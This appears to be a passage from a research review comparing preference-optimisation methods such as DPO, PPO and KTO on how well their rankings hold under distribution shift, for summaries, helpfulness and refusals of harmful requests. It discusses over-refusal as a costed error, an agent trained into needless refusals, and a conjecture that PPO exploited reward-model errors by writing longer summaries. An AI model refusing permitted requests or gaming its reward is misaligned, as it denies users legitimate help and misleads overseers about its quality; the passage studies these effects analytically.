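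The SFT model has no news score, so the test can't show how much either method improved news summaries. Rafailov and colleagues concluded only that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and asked for a more comprehensive study.

### PPO, best-of-16 and plain fine-tuning

Later the same year, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared PPO with SFT and with best-of-16 sampling. PPO was the only preference optimiser in the study, so we can't use it to rank preference optimisers. But PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, which helps separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning.

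For the summary task, they trained LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested it on more Reddit posts and on CNN/DailyMail. They chose learning rates using only Reddit data, because a developer usually has no target data to tune on. For general instructions, they used the models released with AlpacaFarm. The source test was a new set of AlpacaFarm-style instructions, and the targets were AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt contains several steps. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

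On summaries, best-of-16 beat PPO, which beat SFT, on both Reddit posts and news. On instructions, PPO came first, best-of-16 second and SFT last on all three test sets. The order of PPO and best-of-16 therefore depended on the task, but it did not change between source and target within either task. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate this difference between the tasks, and the models for the two tasks came from different training procedures.

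The generalisation gaps were less uniform. On news, all three methods lost about the same amount. SFT and best-of-16 had equal gaps. Best-of-16 only picks among the SFT model's own summaries, so this is the expected result if the reward model worked as well on news as on Reddit posts. The reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8% on Reddit pairs to 71.6% on news pairs, but human raters also agree less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit), which may explain the whole drop.

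On AlpacaEval the gaps in win rate against a fixed reference were again equal, but when GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, PPO and best-of-16 both did about 3.5 points better against SFT than they had on the source. On Sequential Instructions PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning grows with the size of the shift, though the news test, also a large shift, doesn't fit that pattern.

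They also had people check GPT-4's verdicts on the summaries, with 25 inputs from each test set and two labellers for each comparison:

| | Reddit, GPT-4 | Reddit, people | News, GPT-4 | News, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 48% | 24% | 30% |
| SFT | 40% | 40% | 8% | 30% |

Kirk and colleagues read this as good agreement. That is fair for individual comparisons, where people and GPT-4 agreed 69–74% of the time. But on news, GPT-4 gave PPO a win rate 16 points higher than SFT's, while people gave the two equal win rates. With 25 inputs, each of these win rates has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the check neither confirms nor refutes PPO's advantage on news, which rests on GPT-4's judgments.

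A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of open models, and milder shifts within the Reddit data: from short posts to long ones, from negative posts to positive ones, and from a relationship-advice forum to all the other forums. A separately trained reward model scored the outputs. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again scored highest, followed by PPO and then SFT, both in and out of distribution on all three splits.

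### The cost in diversity

PPO's higher scores came with less varied summaries. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured how much the 16 differed. One measure counts distinct word sequences. Another is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, so 16 summaries with the same meaning score close to 0. With OPT-6.7B, PPO scored 0.07 on the first measure and SFT scored 0.79. On the second, PPO scored 0.06 and SFT scored 0.45. PPO's summaries were also less varied than SFT's with LLaMA-7B.

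When they instead compared one summary from each of many posts, the two OPT models were equally varied by both measures (0.87 and 0.73). With LLaMA-7B, PPO was slightly less varied. So a PPO model mostly writes different summaries for different posts, but if asked sixteen times about one post, it writes nearly the same summary each time. Readers who see only one summary won't notice this, but it limits how much users gain from pressing "regenerate" and how much developers gain from running best-of-$N$ on top of a PPO model, because the candidates are so similar.

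Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalties between 0.01 and 1, and higher ones generally gave less variety and worse summaries. They don't explain this result, though one would expect a stronger penalty to increase variety by pulling the model back towards the more varied SFT model. On instructions they found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts and instruction answers are long.

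### Facts and brevity on general instructions

A single win rate mixes several qualities. In 2025 Janiak and colleagues scored them separately on the same instruction tests, and added Reddit summaries as a third target. Their starting point was an SFT version of LLaMA-7B, which they trained further with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on a mixture of general instructions and safety records. (The safety scores belong with the other results on harmful requests.) Best-of-16 used PPO's reward model. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference on each quality, and a tie counted as a success. These are the success rates at temperature 1:

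| | Factuality, source | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential | Conciseness, source | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Conciseness, Sequential | Conciseness, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 58.0 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 53.4 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 40.1 | 31.9 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
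| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 62.1 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 53.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 37.3 | 12.0 |

On factuality, PPO leads DPO by 1.1 points on the source, a lead smaller than its standard error. DPO leads by 7.3 points on AlpacaEval and 9.6 on Sequential Instructions, about three and four times the respective standard errors. The two methods are therefore better described as tied on the source, with DPO ahead on the targets, than as reversing rank. The source scores alone gave no reason to prefer DPO.

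ORPO is a similar case. At temperature 0.1 it had the best factuality of all the methods on the source, 80.3% against KTO's 78.3%, but it trailed KTO by 6.8 points on Sequential Instructions. At temperature 1 KTO was ahead on the source as well, so ORPO's lead there depended on the sampling temperature and was weak to begin with.

PPO's position at low temperature is unclear because Janiak and colleagues print two sets of scores for it. One table gives it 74.5% for factuality on Sequential Instructions and another gives 84.2%, which would put it first. The PPO model in the second set is also much wordier, scoring 30.6% for conciseness on the source instead of 64.2%. The second set may come from AlpacaFarm's released PPO model, which they describe as strongly tending towards long answers. That would also help to explain why PPO did so well on Sequential Instructions in 2023, since Kirk and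 colleagues tested the released model and an answer to a prompt with several steps has to be long enough to complete them all. The tables agree on PPO at temperature 1.

DPO and KTO are more factual but wordier. On the source data, they match or beat the reference for conciseness in only about two comparisons in five, roughly 20 points below the other methods except best-of-16. On Reddit summaries, a task almost absent from their training data, they score 10 and 13 points higher. Janiak and colleagues say that they performed "exceptionally well" there, but the improvement only brought them level with the other methods. The four optimisers and SFT all score between 52.9% and 53.7%, differences too small to be meaningful with 1,311 prompts. The pattern is the same at temperature 0.1.

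The methods may converge on summaries because a request for a summary fixes the length of the answer far more than an open question does, which leaves less room for a habit of adding detail. The judge may also be poor at telling two fairly short summaries apart. In the version that Janiak and colleagues presented at a student workshop in March 2026, people agreed with the judge on 77.6% of factuality verdicts but only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts. The workshop version also adds confidence intervals and checks with two other judges, and it narrows the main claim from the 2025 wording, that DPO and KTO "excel in factual accuracy", to say that they have the strongest factual robustness "in our OOD setting". The table supports the later wording, because DPO's factuality was unremarkable on the source data.

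Best-of-16 is the exception on Reddit summaries, scoring 12.0% for conciseness against 52.9% for the SFT model that generated its candidates. The reward model was trained on instructions where raters tended to prefer long answers, and it apparently gave the highest score to the wordiest of the sixteen summaries. PPO was trained with the same reward model but scored 53.7%, because it uses the reward model only during training, on source prompts. Best-of-16 uses it on every new prompt, including kinds the reward model has never seen. In the 2023 result on news, by contrast, the reward model still worked well and best-of-16 came first.

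### Five optimisers on news articles

In 2026 Karouzos and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing five optimisers and SFT on two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In their "source-only" training, the model first learns to imitate source answers and then trains on source judgments. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on the same judgments.

All the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For summaries and questions, each run made one pass through the data. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO, $10^{-6}$ for PPO and GRPO, and slightly lower for KTO. The models wrote their test answers at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5-nano compared them with the human references in random order. Every score comes from the final checkpoint.

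These are the summary results for Llama-3.1-8B after source-only training, with each method's gain over the SFT model:

| | Reddit posts | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | | |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +30.30 | +22.02 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +21.49 | +15.03 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +3.00 | +22.71 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | +1.39 | −0.77 |
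| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −15.27 | +23.62 |

The source order is DPO, KTO, GRPO, ORPO, PPO, and the target order is PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO. PPO goes from last to first. Of the ten pairs, four keep their order (DPO–KTO, DPO–ORPO, KTO–ORPO and GRPO–ORPO) and six change it, so

$$\tau = \frac{4-6}{10} = -0.2.$$

Much of this apparent reversal in the ranking is noise. Three of the six pairs that switch order are among PPO, GRPO and DPO, whose news win rates lie within 1.6 points of each other, a difference that would take thousands of prompts to confirm. If those three pairs count as ties on the target, $\tau$ becomes $(4-3)/10 = 0.1$. If the target order were shuffled at random, $\tau$ would be −0.2 or lower 41% of the time.

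DPO led GRPO by 27 points and PPO by 46 on Reddit posts, but was level with both on news articles. A developer summarising news would have had no reason to choose DPO for quality, though it costs less to train.

The other three changes are larger. GRPO trailed KTO by 18.5 points on Reddit posts but led it by 7.7 on news. PPO trailed KTO by 36.8 points on Reddit posts and led it by 8.6 on news, and it trailed ORPO by 16.7 and led it by 24.4. About 650 test prompts per model would be enough to establish even the smallest of these leads. These changes are rank reversals between the models that Karouzos and colleagues trained, but it is harder to tell whether the methods themselves reverse rank, because each had only one run.

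Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between offline and online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of source judgments, so every step strengthens whatever distinguishes the better answers in that set, including features peculiar to Reddit. In online training, the answers keep changing. This explanation fits the sizes of the gaps in the table, but it fits the last column less well, because DPO gained as much on news as the online methods did. DPO differed by gaining a further 30 points on Reddit posts. "Over-specialisation" is perhaps a harsh name for that, since DPO's gain on the target was no smaller.

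The three methods that tied on news differ in diversity. On the embedding measure, the SFT model's news summaries scored 0.46, GRPO's 0.35, DPO's 0.24 and PPO's 0.21. DPO also shows the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found with PPO, so the loss is not limited to reinforcement learning. GRPO reached the same win rate as DPO and PPO with a smaller loss of variety.

### The same test with OLMo, and with a different first stage

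The reversals involving PPO did not appear with OLMo-3-7B. After source-only training, GRPO led PPO by 51.10% to 48.21% on Reddit posts and by 42.80% to 41.70% on news. PPO also did worse on news than on Reddit posts, as one would expect.

Whether DPO worked on OLMo depended on a small difference in the starting model. When DPO was applied directly to the pretrained model, without an SFT stage, the judge's scores were 41.10% on Reddit posts and 40.10% on news, almost exactly the same as before training. When Karouzos and colleagues first fine-tuned OLMo on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, its Reddit score stayed just as low, but DPO on the same Reddit judgments then raised it to 87.8%.

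The mixture also changed the ranking for Llama-3.1-8B:

| After SFT on both kinds of summary | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.72 | 68.50 |
| GRPO | 67.94 | 60.74 |
| PPO | 62.50 | 58.10 |
| KTO | 60.92 | 55.40 |
| ORPO | 60.76 | 57.03 |

Now only KTO and ORPO, which were 0.16 points apart on the source, change places, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. The five methods, the judge and the preference judgments, which came from Reddit alone, are the same as before. This is no longer a pure out-of-distribution test, because the models had seen news summaries during SFT, but it shows that the optimisers themselves account for little of the earlier disagreement between rankings ($\tau = -0.2$).

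Online methods did not always transfer better. With OLMo and the mixed SFT stage, the gap for GRPO, an online method, was 16.58 points, larger than KTO's (15.29) and about twice ORPO's (8.47).

### Engineering questions and cooking questions

The second test trained the models on AskEngineers and tested them on AskCulinary, with the better-rated human reply as the answer to beat. Here the win rates hardly moved. These are the offline methods with Llama-3.1-8B and source-only training:

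| | AskEngineers | AskCulinary |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 54.59 | 61.37 |
| DPO | 60.73 | 61.45 |
| KTO | 61.03 | 58.95 |
| ORPO | 54.14 | 58.34 |

KTO leads DPO by 0.3 points on engineering and trails it by 2.5 on cooking, so their ranking reverses, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. With OLMo, three methods scored even closer together on cooking questions, with KTO at 58.55%, GRPO at 58.30% and PPO at 58.15%.

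Karouzos and colleagues conclude that this shift leaves helpfulness largely unaffected, probably because what makes an answer helpful carries over from one forum to the other more easily than a style of summary does. The check with the domain-aware prompt showed that the gap is small partly because the judge did not penalise engineering-style answers about food. But a simpler reading of the Llama table is that the training did not transfer to cooking. The untrained model already won 61.37% there, and none of the three methods improved on that by more than a tenth of a point, although DPO and KTO gained about six points on engineering.

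The pattern is clearer with OLMo. Its SFT model, trained only on engineering answers, won 64.35% of comparisons on cooking. KTO, GRPO and PPO all scored about six points lower, so stopping after SFT would have been best for cooking questions.

### Why DPO's lead over PPO grew in 2023 and vanished in 2026

Two studies moved DPO and PPO from Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail and got different answers. It helps to look at each method's gap before looking at the lead:

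| | DPO's gap | PPO's gap | DPO's lead on Reddit | DPO's lead on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-J | 25 | 31 | +4 | +10 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Llama, source-only | 31.8 | −15.4 | +45.6 | −1.6 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Llama, mixed SFT | 19.2 | 4.4 | +25.2 | +10.4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo, mixed SFT | 20.9 | 3.4 | +41.5 | +24.0 |

DPO lost a similar amount on news in all four rows, between 19 and 32 points. The near tie comes from one unusual PPO model, in the second row, which scored higher on news than on the posts it had trained on. PPO scored no higher on news in the other three rows, and its score also dropped on news in the 2023 experiments with LLaMA-7B.

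The difference in base models can't fully explain this. Llama-3.1-8B is much stronger than GPT-J, and DPO's win rates rose accordingly, from 61% to 90% on Reddit posts and from 36% to 58% on news. PPO's win rate also rose on news, from 26% to 60%, but it fell on Reddit posts from 57% to 44%, which a stronger base model should not cause.

The judge changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5-nano, but the instructions were similar. Both judges were asked which summary covers the important points, and both prompts mention conciseness. The two models may still judge summaries differently, and ruling that out would require scoring both sets of summaries with both judges.

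The sampling temperature may matter more. In the 2023 comparison, PPO's summaries were sampled at temperature 0, its best setting. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO's win rate fell to about the level of the base GPT-J model as the temperature rose, while DPO's changed much less. Human raters preferred PPO summaries sampled at temperature 1 to those sampled at temperature 0 in only 17% of comparisons. The 2026 comparison used temperature 0.7 for every method. That could have lowered PPO's results on Reddit posts by several points, though it should have lowered its results on news as well.

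This leaves the quality of the PPO training. The 2023 PPO model was only 4 points behind DPO on the source distribution. The 2026 model ended 15 points below the SFT model it started from. Because PPO made the model worse at the task it was trained on, the training run evidently failed, and DPO's 46-point lead over that model on the source distribution is weak evidence about DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the result partly to PPO's known instability, which made the model forget some of what SFT had taught it about Reddit posts, and they warn against taking the high news score as a sign of general skill. Forgetting would explain the 15-point drop on Reddit posts but not the 24-point rise on news, since losing one skill does not create another. The forgetting would also be unusual, because models normally forget an old task while training on a new one, and this model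 trained on Reddit prompts throughout, with a reward fitted to judgments of Reddit summaries.

Another possibility is that PPO exploited errors in the reward model, so that the learned reward kept rising while the judge rated the summaries worse. Length is one way this could happen. An SFT model trained on Reddit writes very short summaries, and the Reddit-trained models of 2020 wrote news summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news. If PPO learned to write longer ones, a judge that favours concise summaries might mark them down against a casual one-line summary of a Reddit post, but mark them up against a newspaper's fuller highlights. This is a guess, but it is easy to check. If it is right, PPO's summaries should be longer than the SFT model's on both datasets, and PPO's Reddit score should recover when the judge compares summaries of similar length.

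Unlike PPO, GRPO did not collapse on Reddit posts. With Llama-3.1-8B and source-only training, it improved on the SFT model by 3 points there and by 23 on news, where it, like PPO, drew level with DPO. So even with PPO set aside, the disappearance of DPO's lead on news in this setting still needs explaining. After the mixed SFT stage, DPO was ahead of GRPO on news by 7.8 points with Llama and by 11 with OLMo.

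## Results on harmful requests

The better answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and a model can err by refusing too little or too much. A comparison of preference optimisers that counts only one of these errors can rank the wrong method first.

### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance is a harmful answer to a harmful request, such as instructions for reading an ex's email. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen my laptop?" The two rates have different denominators:

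$$\mathrm{FAR}=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered harmfully}}{\text{harmful requests}},\qquad \mathrm{FRR}=\frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0%, so no model can rank above it on FAR alone, even though its false refusal rate (FRR) is 100%.

Averaging the rates doesn't fix this. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, reports harmful-response rates on three sets of dangerous requests and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous. It then takes the plain mean of the four. A model that refused everything would score 0, 0, 0 and 100%, a mean of 25%, and would beat a model that scored 30% on all four. It is better to weigh the errors by how often each kind of request arrives and how much each error matters. If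 a share $h$ of requests is harmful, and a harmful answer is $c$ times as bad as a needless refusal, the cost per request is

$$h\,c\,\mathrm{FAR}+(1-h)\,\mathrm{FRR}.$$

Preference training alone can cause false refusals. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent trained with DPO on compliance officers' judgments of answers about expected yields, market forecasts and client privacy. At first, 8% of its responses were false refusals. The developers added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, which reduced the rate to 1.5%. So a method's false refusal rate also depends on its data and settings.

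### Six methods on two new safety datasets

The widest safety comparison is by Janiak and colleagues, whose LLaMA-7B models learned from instructions and safety records together. The safety part was 10,796 PKU-SafeRLHF records, each with one safe answer and one unsafe one. The test sets held 2,465 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. The judge compared each answer with a safe reference answer. These are the false acceptance rates at temperature 0.1, in percent:

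| | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |

KTO beats PPO by 1.6 points on the source (about 2.5 standard errors) but loses to it by 13.2 points on BeaverTails (about 6 standard errors) and 36.7 on DataAdvisor (about 24). At temperature 1, KTO's source lead is smaller (1.2 points, two standard errors), but the pattern is the same. The rank reversal between these trained models is real, though retraining them could change it.

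PPO also gave fewer harmful answers than DPO on DataAdvisor, 4 in 1,000 compared with 26. At temperature 1 the two were about equal, with 20 and 24. DPO had the best safety on BeaverTails, but PPO was at least as good on DataAdvisor, so these results only partly support Janiak and colleagues' claim that DPO was safest both in and out of distribution.

Six methods form 15 pairs. One pair changes order on BeaverTails and two on DataAdvisor, so

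$$\tau_{\text{BeaverTails}}=\frac{14-1}{15}=0.87,\qquad \tau_{\text{DataAdvisor}}=\frac{13-2}{15}=0.73.$$

Both values are high, and yet a developer who chose KTO over PPO because of the source scores would get 371 harmful answers per thousand DataAdvisor requests instead of 4. Tau counts swaps and ignores their size. (At temperature 1 best-of-16 and ORPO swap as well, which lowers the values to 0.73 and 0.60, but their source scores differ by only half a point.)

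KTO's rate is 74% below the SFT model's on the source, but only 46% below on BeaverTails and 59% below on DataAdvisor. PPO's rate is 65% below the SFT model's on the source, 69% below on BeaverTails and more than 99% below on DataAdvisor. The refusal behaviour learned through PPO carried over fully to the new requests, but a good part of that learned through KTO did not.

Janiak and colleagues say that PPO's safety depends heavily on its reward model, and point out that best-of-16 improved on SFT using the same reward model. The improvement was modest. At temperature 1, the SFT model answered 58.1% of BeaverTails requests harmfully and best-of-16 answered 45.3% harmfully. If each of the sixteen candidates had an independent 58.1% chance of being harmful, nearly every request would have at least one safe candidate. So either the SFT model answers some requests harmfully almost every time,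 or the reward model often scores a harmful candidate above a safe one. PPO reduced the rate to 17.9% with the same reward model. Training with PPO can make rare refusals common, while best-of-16 can only choose from the SFT model's answers. At low temperature the sixteen candidates are nearly alike, and best-of-16 does even worse (88.1% harmful on DataAdvisor, against 73.9% at temperature 1).

ORPO transferred worst of the four optimisers, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that the imitation term in its loss is the cause. But KTO's rate rose almost as steeply without such a term, so the term is at best part of the explanation.

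### What the false refusals add

At temperature 0.1 every method refused between 0% and 2.2% of the harmless instructions from AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. It would be easy to conclude that false refusals don't matter here. Take the harmful requests from BeaverTails and the harmless ones from AlpacaEval, though. DPO's two error rates are 12.6% and 2.2%, and PPO's are 18.0% and 0.9%. If one request in a hundred is harmful, DPO has the lower cost only when

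$$0.01\,c\,(0.180-0.126) > 0.99\,(0.022-0.009),$$

which means that a harmful answer must count as at least 24 times as bad as a needless refusal. Many developers would accept that weight, but it is a choice, and FAR alone hides it. It also depends on the sampling. At temperature 1 PPO refused 5.2% of AlpacaEval prompts and DPO still 2.2%, so DPO was better on both counts.

These harmless prompts are an easy test because they barely resemble dangerous requests. XSTest-style prompts, which do, would separate the methods better. PPO might do poorly on them, since its false refusals rose steeply when the KL divergence exceeded 6. Janiak and colleagues tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence below that level, so PPO's low rate is partly a result of deliberate tuning.

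The judge's verdicts on refusals seem sound, since three annotators agreed with all of them and GPT-4o agreed with about 99%. GPT-4o-mini agreed with only about half, so a cheaper judge could have produced quite different false refusal rates.

Refusals also differ in proactivity, meaning whether they offer a useful alternative. On DataAdvisor at temperature 0.1, DPO scored 55.7% for proactivity and PPO scored 22.1%. PPO, which gave the fewest harmful answers, was therefore much less useful to someone who had a legitimate concern but worded the question badly. DPO's advantage probably comes from its long answers, which also lowered its conciseness scores on ordinary instructions.

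### From cybercrime to violence

Karouzos and colleagues trained models on 12,300 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. Their safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier does not flag, so higher is better. "Direct" means without an SFT stage. These are results for OLMo-3-7B without pseudo-labels, which lifted most models' scores above 95%:

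| | Cybercrime | Violence | Gain on cybercrime | Gain on violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.94 | 48.22 | | |
| KTO, direct | 74.52 | 76.49 | +38.58 | +28.27 |
| DPO, direct | 55.20 | 58.12 | +19.26 | +9.90 |
| ORPO, direct | 47.00 | 42.67 | +11.06 | −5.55 |
| KTO after SFT | 65.74 | 61.56 | +29.80 | +13.34 |
| GRPO after SFT | 46.34 | 46.63 | +10.40 | −1.59 |

The three directly trained models rank in the same order as they do by source score. KTO leads DPO by 19 points on cybercrime and 18 on violence, so choosing by source score would have picked the right method here. Every method improved less on violence than on cybercrime, and ORPO and GRPO ended below the untrained model on violence. KTO and DPO still score higher on violence than on cybercrime because the untrained model's score was already 12 points higher there.

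The losses may be specific to OLMo. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO raised the cybercrime score from 38.40% to 43.90% and the violence score from 32.90% to 39.50%.

SFT on the safer cybercrime answers transferred little to violence, where the models scored only about 39–42%. KTO, which learns from answers labelled safe or unsafe, gained 28 points on violence after training on the same cybercrime data. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that refusing cybercrime does not transfer to violence therefore seems too general.

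The score is hard to interpret, however, because Karouzos and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens and did not measure false refusals. A directly trained model has had no SFT stage to teach it to answer questions, and the classifier has nothing to flag in an off-topic response. KTO's 76% could therefore include refusals, changes of subject and nonsense. Testing the same model on harmless questions would distinguish between these.

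### Why the two studies disagree about KTO

Janiak and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was safer when trained with DPO than with KTO, by a wide margin on new requests. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite with OLMo. The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One difference between the two studies is their data. Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, while Karouzos and colleagues used judgments of relative safety, in which the safer answer can still be harmful. KTO won on the relative judgments, which is unexpected because KTO then treats some harmful answers as desirable. Perhaps the relative judgments hurt DPO more, since Xu and colleagues made DPO much safer just by discarding pairs with the same safety label. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO may have benefited from learning on single labelled answers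 instead of pairs.

The base model matters at least as much. Janiak and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Qwen2, and these are its false acceptance rates at temperature 1 beside those of LLaMA-7B:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
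| Qwen2, DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2, KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2, ORPO | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

With Qwen2, KTO beats DPO on all three datasets. The new base model reversed the order of DPO and KTO everywhere, while moving to new requests reversed it nowhere. Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two models, but for the safety of DPO and KTO they plainly aren't. There is no Qwen2 result for PPO, so the clearest reversal in the study, between KTO and PPO, rests on LLaMA-7B alone. (The Qwen2 results also include an SFT model with a false acceptance rate of 0.4% on BeaverTails and a false refusal rate of 60.3% on Sequential Instructions. The two numbers have probably changed places, since the study also gives this model a safety gap of 42 points on BeaverTails.)

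The SFT stage could also explain some of the disagreement. When SFT on cybercrime answers came first, KTO's violence score was 15 points lower on OLMo and fell from 70.50% to 35.50% on Llama-3.1-8B. Janiak and colleagues always trained KTO on top of an SFT model, which fits their poor result on LLaMA-7B but not their good one on Qwen2. SFT doesn't always weaken KTO, either. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compared DPO and KTO for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and SFT followed by KTO cut toxicity by 99%, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). But that experiment trained on the dialect it targeted, so it isn't evidence about transfer.

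Finally, the two studies score replies differently. One uses a judge that sees a safe reference answer and can mark down an evasive reply that still helps with the crime, while the other uses a moderation classifier that checks the reply for harmful content. Scoring both studies' replies with both methods would take little effort, but nobody has published the results of doing so. I expect it would be more likely to change the size of KTO's lead on OLMo than to reverse it.

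### Refusals in other languages

Safety training is mostly in English, and models refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, took 100 PKU-SafeRLHF records, machine-translated them into six other languages and trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting 700 pairs with ten methods. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages. Their attack success rate is close to a false acceptance rate, except that an unrelated reply also counts against the model. Some of the results, in percent:

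| | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.60 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 |
| SFT | 12.70 | 31.43 | 31.75 | 39.37 |
| DPO | 6.35 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 |
| KTO | 4.76 | 21.59 | 30.79 | 42.86 |
| ORPO | 9.52 | 15.24 | 18.73 | 21.27 |
| SimPO | 9.21 | 30.48 | 40.63 | 42.22 |

These results show how far an English ranking can be trusted in other languages, but not in unseen ones, because every language tested was in the training data. Among the five trained models, KTO ranks first in English and last in Swahili, and the two rankings have a tau of −0.4. Much of this disagreement is noise, because SFT, DPO, KTO and SimPO are within six points of one another in Swahili and none clearly improved on the untrained model. ORPO improved on it by 16.5 points. Its imitation term can't fully explain that gain, since SFT on the same data brought no clear improvement.

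DPO did better than ORPO in English but worse in the other five languages tested. DPO's lead in English was ten requests, or about 1.5 standard errors, while ORPO's lead in Swahili was more than four standard errors. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern with smaller differences. On a second benchmark, AdvBench-X, ORPO was slightly ahead in English as well, and DPO was ahead in Bengali with LLaMA-3.1. These results suggest that the two methods are about level in English and that ORPO is better in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues' own method, MPO, pulls the model's preference for safe answers in each language towards its preference in English. It did better than both DPO and ORPO, with 2.2% in English and 10.8% in Swahili.

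A test on unseen languages comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen-3-8B on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it on those four and six more. The attack success rates below come from two sets of requests:

| | Bengali (trained), MultiJail | Italian (unseen), MultiJail | Javanese (unseen), MultiJail | Bengali (trained), PKU-SafeRLHF | Javanese (unseen), PKU-SafeRLHF |
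|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 13.97 | 19.68 | 21.80 | 18.00 |
| SFT | 8.89 | 6.03 | 35.87 | 22.60 | 16.60 |
| DPO | 15.56 | 8.89 | 23.17 | 15.00 | 17.00 |
| KTO | 15.24 | 8.89 | 21.27 | 14.80 | 13.00 |
| ORPO | 17.78 | 8.25 | 20.95 | 18.00 | 15.40 |
| SimPO | 18.10 | 8.89 | 23.49 | 18.60 | 14.80 |

On MultiJail, SFT is safer than all four preference optimisers in Bengali and much less safe than all four in Javanese. Both differences are larger than chance would readily produce. SFT is also the safest of the five methods in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, which were absent from the training data just as Javanese was, so the Javanese result does not reflect a general failure on unseen languages. The pattern does not hold on the PKU-SafeRLHF requests, where SFT is the least safe of the five in Bengali and unremarkable in Javanese.

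DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO perform similarly throughout. Averaged over the four unseen languages other than Javanese and Swahili, their MultiJail rates lie between 8.6% and 9.5%. In Swahili, every method fails on about 95% of requests, as the untrained model did. Qin and colleagues had two other models judge the same answers and got consistent rankings of the methods, so the choice of judge probably does not explain the odd result in Javanese.

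### From chat to tool use

No published study seems to have compared preference optimisers by training on chat and testing on requests that a model carries out with tools, such as sending an email or running a program. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a paper on safety and tool-use decisions in AI agents, cites work reporting that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls. If that is right, a ranking from BeaverTails or MultiJail is weak evidence about agents. Testing on tool use would also need different scoring, because a harmful tool call can consist of an ordinary file name and address, with no harmful text for a moderation classifier to find.

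## Effects of tuning, random seeds and model size

In most of the comparisons on summaries and harmful requests, each method was trained once, with one set of training settings, on one or two base models. Any of these choices can favour one method over another. A method that transfers well may still score below other methods on the target distribution because of poor settings or an unlucky training run, and a larger model can change the ranking on the same prompts.

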